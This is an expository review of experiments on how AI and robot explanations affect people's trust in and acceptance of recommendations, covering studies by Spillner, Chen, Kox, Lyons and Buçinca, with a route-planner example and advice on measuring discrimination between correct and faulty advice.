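An explanation can change behaviour. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They saw a student's grades, finances and background, made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. The AI's suggestion was correct for 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had influenced it most, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a written text.

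The 283 participants in the analysis switched to the AI's answer in 48% of disagreements when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. The difference, called discrimination, was 14 percentage points. The table shows how discrimination varied with the type of explanation and people's experience of AI.

| Participants | Explanation | Switched to correct advice | Switched to faulty advice | Discrimination |
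|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to AI | Text | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3 points |
| Experienced with AI | Text | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14 points |
| Experienced with AI | Bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6 points |

The text explanations persuaded newcomers to accept about three quarters of the AI's suggestions, whether or not they were correct.

These figures are much less certain than they look. Spillner and colleagues present them as a description of the data, not a test. Their averages for newcomers and experienced users imply that only about a fifth of the cases came from newcomers, so the top row probably rests on around 15 people. With so few, the true gap between correct and faulty advice could easily be 20 points. The researchers also collected the data in two rounds. In the round without text or bar charts, they chose the AI's suggestions in advance, while in the other a deliberately weakened statistical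 model produced them. The AI may therefore have made different mistakes in the two rounds, some of them harder to spot.

The finding about attention is probably more solid. People took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. In one case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. The AI had agreed with all of them on that case, so they had little reason to read on. People seem to read explanations mainly when the advice surprises them. Experimenters who average over all advice will therefore mix cases where people read the explanation with many where they barely glanced at it.

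Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire, but Spillner and colleagues don't report the scores. They treat switching as a sign of trust, so their results can't show whether the text made newcomers trust the AI more or only made its suggestions seem correct.

#### Showing the AI's reasoning

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested what happens when people know something that the AI doesn't, like the driver in the farm-lane example who has just seen that the lanes are flooded. In their study, 752 people decided which job candidates to hire. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, and were told that the AI couldn't see this. Participants made a decision, saw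 the AI's recommendation and decided again. Some saw no reasoning from the AI, some saw one paragraph and some saw three lines of argument.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, person knew more | Gain in accuracy from knowing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

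Seeing the AI's reasoning made people agree with it more in both halves of the experiment. In the first half this helped a little, because the AI was more accurate than people who had the same information. In the second half, people with the extra rating were more accurate than the AI, so agreeing with it more often meant making less use of what they knew. Participants became more willing to overrule the AI when they had information it lacked, but less so when they saw its reasoning.

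A four-point rise in overall agreement can mean a larger rise in the switch rate. For example, if people's first decisions differed from the AI's recommendation in 30% of cases, the switch rate rose by about 13 points.

"Trust" in the paper's title means this agreement, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning raised trust as an attitude. Participants answered ten questions about their trust in AI, but only before the task. The researchers used the scores to check that the groups were similar. Because participants recorded a decision before each recommendation, the same data could be used to test whether those scores predicted who would switch.

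The reasoning was also tidier than what a language model normally produces before answering. For the extensive version, the researchers had a model write three reasons that supported the final decision. For the brief version, they told it that the decision must be clear, not something like "difficult to decide". Participants therefore read a one-sided case for each recommendation. Reasoning that showed uncertainty might have helped them see when to overrule the AI.

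### Explaining behaviour that people didn't expect

Neither of those experiments measured how surprising the advice was. Two robot experiments come closer, because the researchers first taught people what to expect.

In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), a four-legged robot led 82 people on a virtual military mission to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. On a training run, the robot crossed a river by the bridge, as planned. On the real mission, it left the planned route before the river came into view. It told half of the participants that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up, and it said nothing to the others.

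Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity four times during each mission. Before the detour, the group that would hear an explanation and the group that wouldn't gave similar ratings. Right after it, the explanation group's ratings were 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. Their trust had stayed about the same, while the other group's had fallen. The detour affected ratings of ability and integrity but not benevolence, so people seem to have doubted the robot's competence and methods more than its motives.

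Half of each group then reached the drop zone two minutes early. The other half failed their mission because the riverbed hadn't fully dried out and had turned to quicksand. Final ratings were 1.6 points lower after failure than after success. Kox and colleagues had expected the explanation to make the drop after failure smaller, but ratings fell by about as much whether or not the robot had given one.

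The robot gave the same explanation before the good detour and the bad one, and until people learned the outcome, the explanation protected their trust equally well in both cases. This is reasonable enough, because they couldn't see the river when the robot turned. But it means an explanation can keep trust high after a surprise without helping people tell whether the surprise is a good one.

The experiment can't show whether the explanation would have made more people follow the robot, because they had to stay close to it for cover. Kox and colleagues suggest that, in practice, a robot could ask permission before doing something unplanned. That would also make a better experiment, since the detour would become a recommendation that people could refuse.

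The robot that explained its detour had also spoken throughout both missions, while the other robot was always silent. Speech alone probably doesn't explain the result, because it made no difference on the training run. An experimenter could test this by adding a robot that announces its detour without giving a reason.

In *Explanations and trust*, Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023) showed 148 people videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned path and later left it. After each search, the robot and its human partner discussed what had happened, and the researchers varied how the robot explained the deviation. Trust fell after the deviation, but it fell least when the robot explained the change by citing something it had noticed in its surroundings. Participants also held the robot more responsible, and the human less, than they had before.

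These explanations came after the robot had acted, so they couldn't have affected whether anyone accepted that deviation, but they might affect whether people accept the next one. For example, a driver who rejected the lanes and later learned about the accident might be more willing to accept the planner's next unexpected recommendation.

Both results fit the probability model, in which a surprise damages trust because the recommended route looked unlikely to be faster. A believable reason makes that seem more likely, so the driver has less cause to doubt the planner and would also be more willing to take the lanes. Trust and acceptance could then rise together without either causing the other. To test for this, an experimenter can ask drivers how likely the lanes are to be faster, both before the recommendation and after the explanation. If drivers who trust the planner more are no more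 likely to take the lanes than others who gave the same answer after the explanation, the explanation probably worked by changing their view of the roads.

### Explaining why it isn't the answer you expected

Most explanations list the reasons for a recommendation. A route planner's explanation might be that the lanes are short, quiet and free of roadworks. But a driver who was about to take the motorway wants to know what is wrong with it.

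A *contrastive explanation* answers that question by giving the reason the agent recommends one option rather than another. Researchers call the recommended option the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. An example is "The motorway is usually faster, but an accident has closed two lanes." Contrastive explanations suit unexpected recommendations well because people tend to ask for them when something has surprised them.

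The difficulty is that the agent has to know what the person was expecting. It can ask, or it can guess. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that guesses. They used the task of choosing the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. One model, trained on an expert's choices, scored how well each exercise suited the person's fitness, goals and preferences. Another, trained on the choices of ordinary people, predicted which wrong answer a participant would be most likely to give. The system then compared the two exercises feature by feature:

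Δ = w × g(fact) − w × g(foil).

Here g is how well an exercise matches the person on one feature, and w is how much weight the expert gives that feature. A positive Δ favours the AI's choice, and a negative Δ favours the foil. When Δ is zero, the two exercises are equally good on that feature and the explanation leaves it out. A language model turned the remaining differences into prose.

One fictional person, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates, and the system predicts that many people would choose resistance training. According to the explanation, resistance training may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would also have included the points that pilates is gentle and that Natalie can do it indoors in a group.

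#### What the experiment measured

The analysis covered 628 participants. Except for some who never had an AI, they answered five questions without help, then 14 with an AI that was right on 71% of them, then five more without help. One group gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the system could use that answer as the foil. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much people learned, how accurate they were with the AI, how often they followed it when it was wrong, and how they felt about the task and the AI.

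| Condition | Right afterwards, without help | Right with the AI | Followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrastive, person's own answer as foil | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People learned more from contrastive explanations with a predicted foil than from ordinary ones. A driver who learned to spot when the motorway would be slow, for example, would eventually find fewer of the planner's correct recommendations surprising. But the contrastive explanations didn't make people any better at rejecting wrong suggestions.

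The closest measure to a trust score was a short questionnaire on *relatedness to the AI*, which covered both connection and trust. People whose own answers were criticised felt less related to the AI than any other group that used one, yet they followed its wrong suggestions as often as the other groups did. This is stronger evidence than the hostile-ship experiment that attitude can change without behaviour changing, because the groups were about twice as large. But it doesn't show that the two are unrelated, since relatedness had a correlation of 0.22 with following wrong suggestions across everyone who had an AI. If that link were causal, a drop in relatedness of half a standard deviation would reduce following by only 0.11 standard deviations, which this experiment could easily have missed.

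Relatedness also correlated with accuracy, at 0.26. Since the AI was usually right, both correlations could arise because people who felt closer to the AI followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. As in many of the earlier studies, though, they gave these ratings only at the end.

#### Why this wasn't a fair test of faulty surprises

When the AI was wrong, it suggested the incorrect exercise that people were most likely to choose on their own. Its wrong suggestions were therefore often expected, and some of the people who seemed to follow them would have given that answer anyway. Its correct suggestions were more surprising, because people without an AI got those questions right only about 31% of the time.

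The predicted foil was also wrong in these cases, so the explanation compared two wrong answers and left out the right one. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the comparison didn't help people resist the wrong recommendation. For the route planner, the important case is a faulty recommendation whose foil is correct, such as when the planner has a false report of an accident and recommends against a clear motorway. A contrastive explanation might then be more dangerous than an ordinary one, because it gives reasons against the driver's correct answer. Or it might help, because it mentions an accident that the driver can see isn't there.

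The main results also don't include how often people gave up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one. This could be calculated for the group that answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, because the researchers recorded their answers before and after seeing it.

### How to judge an explanation

An experimenter should report how an explanation affects the trust score, acceptance of correct surprising recommendations and rejection of faulty ones, because any of the three can change without the others. The table shows invented results for a planner that makes 20 correct and 20 faulty surprising recommendations. As before, each correct one saves 20 minutes and each faulty one adds 20.

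| What the planner says | Trust score (1–7) | Correct surprises accepted | Faulty surprises rejected | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 40 |
| "We've found you a better route" | 5.2 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 40 |
| "Our AI has studied two million trips" | 5.2 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 40 |
| Which accident or roadworks it is avoiding | 4.6 | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 180 |

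A company that looked only at trust scores would choose either of the middle two messages. If it looked only at how often drivers accept unexpected routes that are correct, it would see no difference between the last two. The message about two million trips saves drivers no more time than giving no explanation, because they accept more bad routes as well as more good ones. Naming the accident or roadworks helps because drivers can sometimes check whether the reason is true. They may know that the roadworks finished last week, or see that traffic is moving freely at the junction.

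The agent should explain its faulty recommendations in the same way as its correct ones. If the experimenter writes careful explanations for the correct routes and clumsy ones for the faulty routes, drivers will look more discerning than they would be with a real planner. A control group should see a message of similar length that contains no real reason, like the one about a better route. Rollwagen and colleagues point to research suggesting that the mere presence of such an empty explanation can raise trust.

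The experimenter should measure trust after people read the explanation but before they learn how the recommendation turned out, because the outcome had a large effect on trust in the mission with the robot.

Measuring discrimination requires the most participants. Suppose that each driver gets one surprising recommendation, either correct or faulty and either explained or not, and that about half of drivers accept. The experimenter then needs about 350 drivers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point improvement in discrimination from the explanation.

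With that many drivers, the experimenter can also check whether trust scores from before the recommendation predict acceptance equally well with and without an explanation. They may predict it less well among drivers who are told about a closed junction, because those drivers can judge the reason for themselves, while drivers given no reason must rely mostly on their opinion of the planner and their own view of the roads. But if drivers can't check whether the junction is closed, their belief in the explanation may also depend on how much they trust the planner.
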